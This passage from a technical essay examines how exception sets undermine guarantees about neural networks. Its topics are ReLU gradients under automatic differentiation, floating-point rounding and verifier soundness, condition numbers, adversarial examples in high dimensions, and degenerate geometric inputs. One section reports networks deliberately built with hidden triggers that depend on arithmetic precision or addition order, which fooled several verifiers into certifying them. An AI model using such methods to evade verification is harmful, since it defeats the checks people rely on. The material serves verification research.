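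The incorrect set, where the network has a derivative but automatic differentiation computes it wrongly, is provably empty if every neuron in every layer has its own bias. Suppose a neuron's ReLU receives exactly 0. A small change to the neuron's bias moves that input to either side of ReLU's kink without affecting any other neuron in the layer. If the network's output had a non-zero derivative with respect to this neuron's output, the network would also have a kink there and would not be differentiable. Wherever the network does have a derivative, automatic differentiation therefore multiplies its arbitrary value for ReLU's derivative at 0 by zero, so the choice of value doesn't matter. This holds for real parameters as well as machine numbers.

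With biases, the earlier example becomes ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(−x + b₂). At x = b₁ = b₂ = 0, this function has a kink in the direction of b₁, so the setting is now in the non-differentiable set. Automatic differentiation still returns 0, which is now reasonable because 0 is the true gradient when x is 0 and both biases are slightly negative. Lee and colleagues prove that, with the usual choices for ReLU's derivative at 0, the computed gradient is always a limit of true gradients at nearby settings. But this requires counting the biases as parameters. If a developer fixes them at 0 and trains only x, the true derivative is 1 again, while the computed one is still 0.

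The non-differentiable set can contain machine numbers, but its share of all settings has a limit:

number of non-differentiable settings / |M|^W ≤ n/|M|.

Here |M| is the number of machine numbers, W is the number of parameters, and n is the total number of kinks in all neurons' activation functions. In a network with only ReLUs, n is the number of ReLUs. There are |M|^W possible parameter settings. If all parameters except one neuron's bias are fixed, at most one value of that bias puts the neuron exactly on a given kink, so at most |M|^(W−1) settings do so. Summing over the n kinks and dividing by |M|^W gives the bound n/|M|.

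For a million ReLUs and 32-bit parameters, the bound is about 1 in 4,300. With 16-bit parameters there are at most 65,536 machine numbers, so the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. The bound is for a single training example and grows in proportion to the number of examples, so 5,000 examples would make it useless at 32 bits too. No general bound can be smaller by more than a factor of two, because Lee and colleagues construct networks that reach at least half of this one.

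Convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, usually don't meet the conditions because they share one bias among many outputs. For fully connected and convolutional layers without biases, Lee and colleagues prove a similar bound with a somewhat different count in place of n, but the incorrect set may then be non-empty. Their results may not apply to networks with connections that bypass a ReLU.

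The theorems also assume that automatic differentiation makes no rounding errors. Experiments by Bertoin and colleagues (2021), discussed by Lee and colleagues, suggest that this assumption matters. Bertoin and colleagues sampled 32-bit parameters and compared the gradients computed with 0 and with 1 as ReLU's derivative at 0. When automatic differentiation ran in 64-bit arithmetic, they found no parameter setting where the gradients differed. In 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, the share of settings where they differed was often large and sometimes reached 100%. The small bound for 32-bit parameters therefore does not guarantee anything about gradients computed in 32-bit arithmetic.

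### The order of addition

Rounding also makes sums depend on their order. In double precision, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between the two, and the default rule rounds it to 2⁵³. Therefore

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

The result can depend on the precision as well: (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

Neural networks add long lists of numbers in every layer, and graphics processors (GPUs) split these sums among many parallel units. The order of addition, and with it the rounded result, can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and sometimes from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore describe the deployed network by the set r(x) of all outputs that the machine might produce for the input x. Suppose a specification requires the output to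 be at least 0 for all x in a domain D. A verifier is theoretically sound if, whenever it reports the specification as proved, the theoretical network satisfies it. It is practically sound if, whenever it reports the specification as proved, every output in r(x) is at least 0 for every x in D that the machine can represent.

Many verifiers guard against their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász and colleagues prove that this is not enough for practical soundness. Suppose a verifier sums 1, 1 and 2⁵³ by adding 1 + 1 first. Every step is exact, so outward rounding changes nothing and both bounds are 2⁵³ + 2. A machine that starts from 2⁵³ and adds 1 twice gets 2⁵³, which is outside the bounds. Szász and colleagues prove a similar failure for a method that adds extra error margins to its bounds.

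Computing the lower bound in the order that gives the lowest result would be enough, but sorting the numbers doesn't reliably find that order. For 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25, adding from largest to smallest gives 2⁵³ + 6, while adding from smallest to largest gives 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme order is NP-hard, which would mean no known method is fast in all cases.

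Rounding can also break properties that follow from a simple formula. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit implementation sometimes decreases. Rounding also undermines the earlier argument that a network violates an inequality either nowhere or on a region of positive volume. That argument requires a continuous network, but a deployed network's output can jump between one machine number and the next, so a violation may consist of a single input.

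### Networks that change with the environment

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine rather than the input. They took a network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits and added neurons that respond to the precision or order of the arithmetic. These neurons have no effect under some conditions but make the network give wrong answers under others.

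One network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The behavior of three others depended on the order of addition. Szász and colleagues ran these three in eight environments, which varied the software library (one of two), the processor (CPU or GPU) and the batch size (one or ten images). For one of them, changing the batch size alone changed the accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. The network with the rarest trigger behaved normally in all eight environments, although some permitted orders of addition would make it fail.

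Szász and colleagues then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (in three configurations), GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A practically sound verifier should not certify any image for these networks. On the first 100 test images, all ten configurations passed this test for the easiest of the order-dependent networks, and four passed for the next one. None passed for the network with the rarest trigger or the one that depended on precision. They attribute the four successes to luck, since those verifiers compute wider bounds or may add numbers in a different order.

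In these cases the size of the exception set hardly matters. A network may have no exceptions near a given image in exact arithmetic, yet give wrong answers for nearly every image when the same parameters run on a real machine. But Szász and colleagues designed these networks to fail, so the results don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and has been formally proved correct for the theoretical network. For three normally trained image classifiers, he searched near certified images for images that the 32-bit network classifies differently, and found them only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people normally use, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search among ordinary images with 256 brightness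 levels found none.

Murray then changed the weights of the MNIST network so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold while the exact calculation hardly changed. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at distance 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within that distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates. Ordinary rounding errors at 32 bits therefore seem too small to matter much in practice, but a proof about the exact calculation does not rule out larger ones.

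### Making the arithmetic predictable

One option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of the same small fraction, such as 1/256. Addition is then exact unless a total becomes too large for the format, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a fixed limit. Szász and colleagues see this as a possible route to practical soundness.

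Verification doesn't become easier in such a format. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete for networks with a fixed arithmetic precision, in fixed or floating point, just as it is for exact fractions. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Here, a proposed solution is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network on it.

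Another approach is to verify the exact computation that the machine performs. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound in practice if the verifier follows the machine's order of operations, precision and rounding. This requires a machine that always uses the same order. *TAO* (2025) notes that some systems enforce such consistency, but that doing so slows them considerably and takes considerable engineering work. Developers also have to keep the verified network and the running one the same through several conversions between file formats and programs. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses this by giving both networks a single definition in Lean.

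Manino and colleagues apply general software verifiers to the network's actual code, including its floating-point operations. According to Murray, the largest networks in their benchmark have 170,000 parameters, far fewer than the largest in the 2026 verification competition, and the verifiers solve few of the tasks.

### Theorems about floating-point networks

Finite arithmetic also makes some positive results possible. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) considers classifiers whose inputs are floating-point numbers between −1 and 1. It proves that for any such classifier that is robust on a set of inputs, there is a floating-point network that gives the same answers on that set and whose robustness can be proved with simple interval bounds. The network has only finitely many inputs to fit. Over the real numbers it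 would have uncountably many, and exact versions of the result are impossible even for some simple functions.

Rounding can even replace the activation function. In exact arithmetic, a network without an activation function can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. In floating point, rounding makes this function nonlinear, and Hwang and colleagues prove that such networks can represent any rounded function on these inputs.

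The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but doesn't give a practical way to train one, and it assumes that the machine adds from left to right. In *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) extend the result about representing functions to any order of addition and to activation functions with small errors. But they fix the order before constructing the network, so their result doesn't provide a single network that works for every order.

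Park and colleagues also prove that some activation functions that work over the real numbers fail in floating point. A network that uses cosine can't give different outputs for 0 and the smallest positive machine number if it must also accept moderately large inputs. Cosine is so flat near 0 that both inputs round to the same output. A very large weight could magnify the difference, but multiplying the larger inputs by that weight would exceed the format's range.

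### Bounding the rounding error

Murray's own reply is to keep the proof about the theoretical network and subtract a bound on the rounding errors. The certifier starts from the margin m, the amount by which the leading class's score exceeds another class's. Let L be a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance in exact arithmetic. Without rounding, an image is robust within distance ε if m > Lε for every other class. Murray instead requires

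m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where m is now the margin that the machine computes. E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at the image itself, and E₂ limits it at any other image within distance ε. Both are necessary because L applies only to exact margins. The proof therefore has to pass from the computed margin to the exact one at the first image, and back again at the second.

For a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most

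((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · (sum of the products' absolute values),

plus a tiny term for numbers close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error of a single operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. The bound holds for every order of addition, so the certifier doesn't have to find the worst one. In the example with 1, 1 and 2⁵³, where u is 2⁻⁵³ and n is 3, the bound allows an error of about 3, which covers the machine's error of 2.

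Murray's certifier rejected all the false certificates he had found. The table shows the percentage of test inputs it certified for four 32-bit networks. For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the rounding error more closely.

| Test set | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
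| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

Including the rounding errors removes few certificates for MNIST but more than half for CIFAR-10. Murray attributes this to the task rather than the network's size, because a network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only about one percentage point. The CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to ε, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, the certifier issues no certificates. For a sum of 784 products, the factor (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 is about 0.00005 at 32 bits and 0.47 at 16 bits.

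The method has so far been tried only on fairly small, fully connected networks with ReLU. Its theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that Murray ran does not. The method also assumes standard floating-point rules, so it doesn't yet cover the combined operations and special number formats that many AI chips use.

Murray describes DeepPoly and DeepZ as sound for floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues found that neither accounts for every possible order of addition. Both claims can be true if Murray's applies only to a fixed order. Most other current verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, assume real arithmetic, so their proofs need a separate bound on the rounding error before they apply to a deployed network.

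## Failures close to an exception

The third premise is that inputs near an exception are harmless. The circle through three points shows how this can be false. Put the points at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, h). The centre of the circle is then at (1, k), where

k = (h² − 1) / 2h.

Exactly one circle passes through the points unless h = 0, when they lie on a line. But at h = 0.001, the centre is about 500 units below the points, and raising h by 0.0001 moves it by about 45 units. At h = 1, the same increase moves it by only 0.0001 units. Someone who has measured h as 0.001, to the nearest 0.0001, knows the position of the centre only to within about 25 units.

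### Condition numbers

The condition number of a problem at a given input is the largest ratio of the relative change in the output to the relative change in the input, for very small changes. In the example, the input is a list of six coordinates, and the output is the position of the centre. The size of the input is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, which is about 2.2. For small h the condition number is about 2.7/h, which is 2,700 at h = 0.001. Errors that grow by this factor remove three to four decimal digits of accuracy, about half of the digits in a single-precision number. At h = 0 the condition number is infinite, and mathematicians call the problem ill-posed.

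Increasing h from 0.001 to 0.0011 is a 10% change, and it moves the centre by only 9% of its distance, so someone who knows h to many significant digits has no difficulty. The problem is errors in the measured coordinates, which don't shrink as the triangle flattens and so grow relative to h.

The condition number also shows how far away the nearest exception is. Putting the three points on a common line requires changing the list of coordinates by at least 0.0008, measured in the same way as its size. Dividing the size by this distance gives about 2,700 again. Demmel (1988), in *The probability that a numerical analysis problem is difficult*, points out that many problems, including matrix inversion and finding the roots of a polynomial, become difficult close to an ill-posed case. For matrix inversion, if size is measured suitably, the condition number is exactly the size of the matrix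 divided by its distance from the nearest matrix that has no inverse.

So a set of ill-posed inputs with measure zero has a neighbourhood of positive measure in which answers are unreliable. Demmel used the shape of the ill-posed set to calculate how likely a random problem is to fall in that neighbourhood. For problems with real numbers, his bounds relied on an unpublished theorem. Bürgisser, Cucker and Lotz, in *The probability that a small perturbation of a numerical analysis problem*, proved a similar theorem with explicit constants. Suppose that the ill-posed inputs all satisfy a polynomial equation whose terms all have degree d, and that the condition number is size divided by distance, as above. If every direction of the input is equally likely, then for large t

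probability that the condition number is at least t ≤ about 8pd/t,

where p is one less than the number of coordinates. The full bound has further terms, which are negligible once t is much larger than pd.

Three points lie on a line if a polynomial of degree 2 in their six coordinates is zero, so p = 5, d = 2 and the bound is 80/t. At most about 3% of random triples are as sensitive as the example, and at most 0.008% have a condition number of a million or more. For inverting a 10-by-10 matrix, p = 99 and d = 10, so the bound is about 7,900/t.

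Bürgisser and colleagues also cover inputs that start on or close to an exception. If a random error of relative size σ then shifts the input, the bound becomes about 8pd/(σt). For three points that start on a line and shift by about 1%, the chance of a condition number above a million is still at most 0.8%. The bound requires the error to be random in every direction, so it doesn't apply when someone enters exact round coordinates.

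A computed answer can be accurate despite a large condition number, because that number measures sensitivity to a change in the input in the worst direction. Lotz and Noferini note that some problems might be solved accurately even where the condition number is infinite.

For low-dimensional problems like the circle, the third premise is therefore false as stated but easy to repair. A guarantee can require the points to be at least a certain distance from any line-up, and the bound limits how many inputs this excludes. But the bound grows with the number of coordinates, so it is weaker for images, which have thousands.

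### Local and global robustness

For a classifier, inputs on the border between two classes correspond to ill-posed inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it.

Local robustness at an input x requires only that the classifier give nearby inputs the same answer as x. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish this from requiring that each nearby input get the correct class of x, or its own correct class. The difference matters when the classifier is wrong at x. A certificate of stability then guarantees only that the classifier remains wrong throughout the neighbourhood, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

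Global robustness applies to a whole domain rather than the area around one input. Leino and colleagues noted that requiring local robustness at every input is too strict. No classifier that gives more than one answer can meet that requirement on a connected domain, meaning one that is in a single piece.

To prove this, suppose that a classifier is robust at distance ε everywhere, and take any two inputs x and y. Because the domain is connected, we can get from x to y through finitely many inputs, each within ε of the one before. The classifier is robust at each of these inputs, so it gives each one the same answer as the one before. It therefore gives the same answer at x and y, which could be any two inputs, so it is constant.

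The proof uses only steps of length at most ε, so inputs don't have to vary continuously. If pixels have 256 levels between 0 and 1, changing one pixel by one level is a step of 1/255, so the result holds for digital images and deployed networks whenever ε is at least 1/255. It doesn't hold if the domain consists of separate clusters more than ε apart, because a classifier can be robust on all of them if its border lies in the gaps.

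On a connected domain, training therefore cannot remove the strip around the border where local robustness fails. A global specification must either exclude this strip or require a property other than local robustness there.

### Ways to exclude the strip

One alternative is to restrict the network's scores instead of its answers. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a network (ε, δ)-globally robust if an output changes by at most δ between any two inputs within ε of each other. A network can satisfy this everywhere, because its scores change continuously even where its answer jumps.

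Athavale and colleagues' small network, for example, outputs 2x₁ where x₁ is larger than x₂, and x₁ + x₂ elsewhere. If neither input changes by more than ε, the output changes by at most 2ε. A classifier built from this network could answer "high" if the output is above 1 and "low" otherwise. For ε = 0.01, its answer is stable wherever the output is below 0.98 or above 1.02. The remaining inputs make up about 3% of the square.

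This excludes inputs by confidence, as did the 2024 work that covers only inputs whose top score is well ahead of the rest. The user can check the condition for each input by running the network once. However, a large lead does not by itself show that the border is far away, because the scores may change very quickly as the input changes.

Murray's certifier excludes inputs **by distance**, comparing the leading score's margin m with a limit on how fast it can change. If L limits the rate of change of all the scores together, Brau and colleagues show that the answer is stable within a Euclidean distance of

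m / (√2 · L).

For L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the calculated distance is about 0.35. The true distance to the border may be much greater, so this method can exclude stable inputs. Multiplying the limits for the individual layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is usually much larger than necessary. Developers therefore train networks to keep L small and the lead large. Some certifiers return no answer when the calculated distance is below ε.

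Li and colleagues exclude inputs by probability. They choose a distribution of realistic inputs and ask how likely a random input x is to have an unacceptable answer within distance r. If inputs near x should get x's correct class, this probability is the classifier's ordinary error rate plus the chance that x is classified correctly but lies within r of the classifier's decision boundary. They draw inputs from a program that generates new examples of each class, because inputs spread evenly over the whole space would mostly be meaningless.

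By a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate such a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. But this assumes that one can tell whether each input has a bad neighbour, and bad neighbours may be far too rare to find by sampling. Li and colleagues therefore also allow a small share of each input's neighbours to violate the requirement. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) objects to such definitions because the tolerated share is a new parameter that needs justification and makes the guarantee harder to interpret. Tolerating bad neighbours also weakens the guarantee considerably, because even a very small share of them can include some that are very close to the input.

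A proof about score changes must cover two runs of the network. Fukuda and colleagues' verifier tracks the difference between the runs at each ReLU. If the difference between a ReLU's two inputs can range from −0.1 to 0.1, the usual straight-line bounds allow the outputs to differ by up to 0.05 even when the inputs are equal, which is impossible. The verifier removes this error by treating positive and negative differences as separate cases, though it can still raise false alarms. On 817 problems from an aircraft collision-avoidance system and several image collections, it solved more cases in less time than methods that split each run's neurons separately.

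### Short distances in high dimensions

A narrow strip covers only a small part of a square, but in high dimensions a narrow strip can contain almost everything. If a flat plane cuts a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions in half, the cut has measure zero on the sphere's surface. But each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so about 95% of the surface lies within 0.02 of the cut. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

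A classifier that is rarely wrong can still have an error close to almost every input. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical input then has length about 100, and two typical inputs are about 141 apart. Suppose also that the classifier is wrong only when the first number exceeds 2.33, which happens for about 1% of inputs. The errors fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Half of all inputs have a positive first number and so lie within 2.33 of an error, and about 99% lie within 4.7 of one.

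Random changes would hardly ever reveal this. A random change of length 10 shifts the first number by only about 0.1. If an input's first number is 0, such a change would almost never cause an error, even though a change of 2.33 in the right direction always does. This is why it matters so much whether a guarantee tolerates a small share of bad neighbours.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far away errors can be, whatever their shape. If errors have total probability μ, below one half, the median distance from an input to the nearest error is at most z(μ), the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. A half-space reaches this limit, which is 2.33 when μ is 1%. Dividing the 1% between two opposite half-spaces would reduce the median distance to about 1.9.

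The limit rises only when errors become rarer, and even then very slowly. Doubling the median distance from 2.33 to 4.65 requires cutting the error rate to about 1 in 600,000. A median distance of 10, which is a tenth of an input's typical length, would require an error rate below 1 in 10²³.

### From spheres to photographs

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which. A ReLU network made no errors on 20 million random inputs. Yet a search along the spheres found errors, at an average distance of about 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

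On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about z(μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate and z(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1 in 10 million and n = 500, this is 0.23. So errors can be too rare to find by random testing and still lie close to most inputs. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to this limit.

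These errors were avoidable, however. One of the designs has an ellipsoid as its border, and it is correct on both spheres if and only if 500 coefficients all lie between 0.59 and 1. All of them did with unlimited training data, but with a million examples more than 300 were outside the range, even though the estimated error rate was at most about 10⁻¹¹. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method, which gives a classifier for the spheres that is nearly perfect even under attack.

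Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that applies even to perfect classifiers. Their inputs lie in an n-dimensional cube with side 1, as images do if each pixel value is between 0 and 1. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the greatest density of that class, where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. A random member of the class is then misclassified, or lies within ε of an input with a different answer, with probability at least

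1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects the exponent, and this version includes the correction. For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3% in any number of dimensions, so the unavoidable strip around the border contains nearly the whole class. A distance of 1 is fairly short for images of 784 pixels, where the diagonal of the cube has length 28.

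The result depends heavily on U, however. If the class fills only a cube with half the side length, U is again 2⁷⁸⁴, and the formula gives no useful information until ε reaches about 13, which is nearly the length of that cube's diagonal. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the distribution of the data, rather than the dimension, is the main cause of adversarial examples.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), by Mahloujifar and colleagues, extended the argument about classifiers with errors to all sufficiently concentrated distributions. In such a distribution, if a set has at least half of the probability, nearly all the remaining probability lies close to it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) added that for some of these distributions, an attacker can find the nearby errors in a reasonable time.

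Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided assumptions about the distribution of photographs. They took real images and added Gaussian noise, whose distribution is known exactly. If a classifier's border is flat and it errs on a share μ of noisy copies of an image, the nearest error is at distance

σ · z(μ)

from the original, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each number. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.23. The small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection consist of 3,072 numbers, so the noise typically moves them by 5.54. An occasional error at that distance therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer.

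Real networks don't have flat borders, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicted the distances well for most test images. In one example, noise moved a photograph of a panda by a typical distance of 31.4, and a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a "poodle" error at distance 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. Training on adversarial examples moved errors further from the images, but it also reduced the error rate in noise.

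This is stronger evidence about photographs than the theorems on spheres and cubes, but only part of it is proved. The isoperimetric inequality proves that a typical noisy image is close to an error, whatever the shape of the border. The formula for the original image is exact only when the border is flat, and for other borders the evidence is observational.

### Do the theorems apply to real images?

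The usual objection is that photographs are not spread out like Gaussian noise or points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues raised it themselves for the MNIST digits. They constructed a half-space that contains about 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Errors could therefore be about five times further away without any improvement in accuracy, so concentration doesn't explain why they are so close on this data.

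Human vision supports the same objection. The theorems cover every possible classifier, including a person who sorts photographs. If photographs satisfied the assumptions of Shafahi and colleagues' theorem with a small U, tiny changes would alter most people's answers on most photographs, and they don't seem to. For the theorems that assume errors, one could reply that people make extremely few errors. But if photographs followed a Gaussian distribution in 10,000 dimensions, a median distance of 10 to the nearest error would require an error rate below 1 in 10²³, which is hard to believe. It is more likely that photographs are distributed differently. People recognise noisy images better than Ford and colleagues' networks do, so this objection doesn't rule out their explanation.

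*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) proposes a different explanation. Realistic images may form a low-dimensional set within the space of all images, with many directions leading out of it. A classifier can be right on this set and wrong just outside it, where it has seen no examples. This may well partly explain the errors on photographs, but Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the spheres themselves, so such errors can also occur within the set the data comes from.

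*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) applies isoperimetric inequalities to networks with random weights. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), concentration is a warning about geometry but probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice by itself.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption about U on three image collections: vegetable seeds, food, and pictures from ten image generators. For each class, they measured the volume of a box that contains all the images in that class, with sides along the directions in which the images vary most. They write this volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values in an image. For seed images of 64 by 64 pixels, n is 12,288 and λ averaged 1.82, so the volume is about 10⁻⁹⁷⁰⁰. At 96 by 96 pixels, λ rose to 2.91.

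With such small volumes, U is so large that Shafahi and colleagues' bound is useless. At 64 by 64 pixels, it would become informative only for changes of about 0.76 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The exact volumes are doubtful, since each seed class had only 300 original images, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues produced the rest by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering them. New photographs could well fall outside the box. But the volumes would have to be wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude for the bound to be useful.

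They then trained 192 networks on versions of the same images at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400, and found that adversarial examples generally became easier to construct at higher resolutions. For one network trained to resist attacks, they measured the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the seed images it had classified correctly. This change fell from 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ at the lowest resolution to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ at the highest. The typical change to a value fell from about 0.026 to 0.005, or from nearly seven of 256 brightness levels to just over one.

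The total Euclidean distance, however, hardly changed. Multiplying the mean squared change by the number of values and taking the square root gives 2.9 at the lowest resolution and 3.2 at the highest. The length of the image as a vector grew about sixfold. This matches the Gaussian example, in which the distance to an error stays the same while the inputs get longer. But the concentration theorems give no useful bound for this data, so they can't explain the result. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the design of the networks or the interaction between geometry and the data.

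If the design of current networks is why their borders lie so close to real images, better networks could keep them further away. Until then, the volume of the strip within ε of the border is a poor guide to how many realistic inputs fall inside it. A developer has to measure that number directly, and measure it again if the resolution or the source of the images changes.

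## Whether ordinary use avoids the exceptions

Suppose that nobody is trying to make an AI system fail. How often the system meets an exception then depends on μ(E), the probability that an input in actual use falls in the exception set E. The fourth premise requires this probability to be zero, or small enough for the number of uses. Over N uses, the expected number of exceptions is

N · μ(E).

The volume of E doesn't appear in this formula. Zero volume guarantees that μ(E) is zero only if the inputs have a density, and many don't, because people draw shapes on grids and controllers steer machines towards a single state. The formula also gives only an average, and the same average can result from scattered failures or from many failures on one day or in one group of users.

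### Points on a grid

Many published algorithms in geometry assume that their input is in general position, meaning it contains no degenerate cases, such as three points on a line. Edelsbrunner and Mücke (1990), in *Simulation of Simplicity*, accept that randomly drawn objects are degenerate with probability zero if their coordinates have unlimited precision. But they note that computers can represent only finitely many numbers, so in practice "we are doomed to work with degenerate data".

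One example is a program that tests whether a point lies inside a polygon. It draws a horizontal ray from the point to the right and counts how often the ray crosses the polygon's edges. An odd number means the point is inside. If the polygon is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the ray from its centre passes through the corner (1, 0), which belongs to two edges. A program that counts both gets 2 and reports the centre as outside. A test point at a random height would almost surely avoid this error, but the centre is one of the first points a person would try.

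Burnikel, Mehlhorn and Schirra, in *On Degeneracy in Geometric Computations*, point out that 100 pixels on a 1,024 by 1,024 screen are very likely to include three on a line. Even if the pixels are picked at random, there are about 1.7 such triples on average, because 100 pixels contain 161,700 triples and each has about a 1 in 95,000 chance of lying on a line. With real-number coordinates, the average would be zero. People who draw plans or diagrams also align things on purpose, which makes degenerate cases like these practically certain.

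Edelsbrunner and Mücke eliminate degenerate cases by moving every point an imaginary, arbitrarily small amount. The program adds a different expression in ε to each coordinate, where ε stands for a tiny positive number whose value the program never chooses. It first calculates with the original coordinates, in exact arithmetic. If the result is zero, the terms with ε decide its sign. For example, if two points have equal horizontal coordinates, the program treats the one with the higher index as lying further left. The programmer can then write the rest of the code for general position.

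Burnikel and colleagues argue that programmers should handle degenerate cases directly instead of imagining that the points have moved. Their main objection is that the program then solves the problem for the moved points, not the original ones. If one line segment ends exactly on another, the imaginary movement may separate them, and the program needs further work to recover the lost intersection. The movement can also make a simple problem large. In a later version of the method, a thousand copies of one point in the plane become a polygon with a thousand corners, and in four dimensions they become a solid with about half a million faces. Handling the degenerate cases directly took about 100 of the 581 lines in a program for intersecting segments, and 134 of the 1,124 lines in a program for convex hulls, the smallest convex shapes containing given points.

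Edelsbrunner and Mücke had conceded that their results apply to the moved points rather than the original ones, and that exact arithmetic made their test program about ten times slower. Both sides agree that ordinary data contain degenerate cases and disagree only about the best way to program for them. The objection about moved points is the most important one for a guarantee. Adding random noise to the pixels of a black-and-white scan gives every pixel a hue with probability one. A theorem about colours with a hue then applies, but the hues are random and unrelated to the picture.

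### Noisy measurements

The premise is much more plausible when the inputs really are noisy measurements. Suppose a device measures two distances, each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 millimetre, and stores them in steps of 0.001 millimetres. The probability that it stores the same number twice is at most about

0.28 · (step size / standard deviation),

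or 1 in 3,500, even if the true distances are equal. Smaller steps make such ties rarer still. Similar reasoning applies to other thin exception sets if the noise varies in every direction, so for raw sensor data one can often defend the premise without knowing what the sensor will be pointed at.

However, the noise helps only if it is still in the data when they reach the system. If the device rounds to whole centimetres, equal distances will usually give equal numbers again. Cameras can record brightness only up to a maximum, so every overexposed pixel gets the same value. Noise also helps little when E is wider than the noise, as with the strip around a classifier's border.

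Some degenerate cases occur however noisy the inputs are. *Efficient Predicate Evaluation using Statistical Degeneracy Detection* (Milenkovic and Sacks, 2022) describes a program that intersects one line segment with three others and passes the three intersection points to a later step. Because the points all lie on the first segment, they stay on a line even when the segments' endpoints move, so the later step always receives a degenerate triple.

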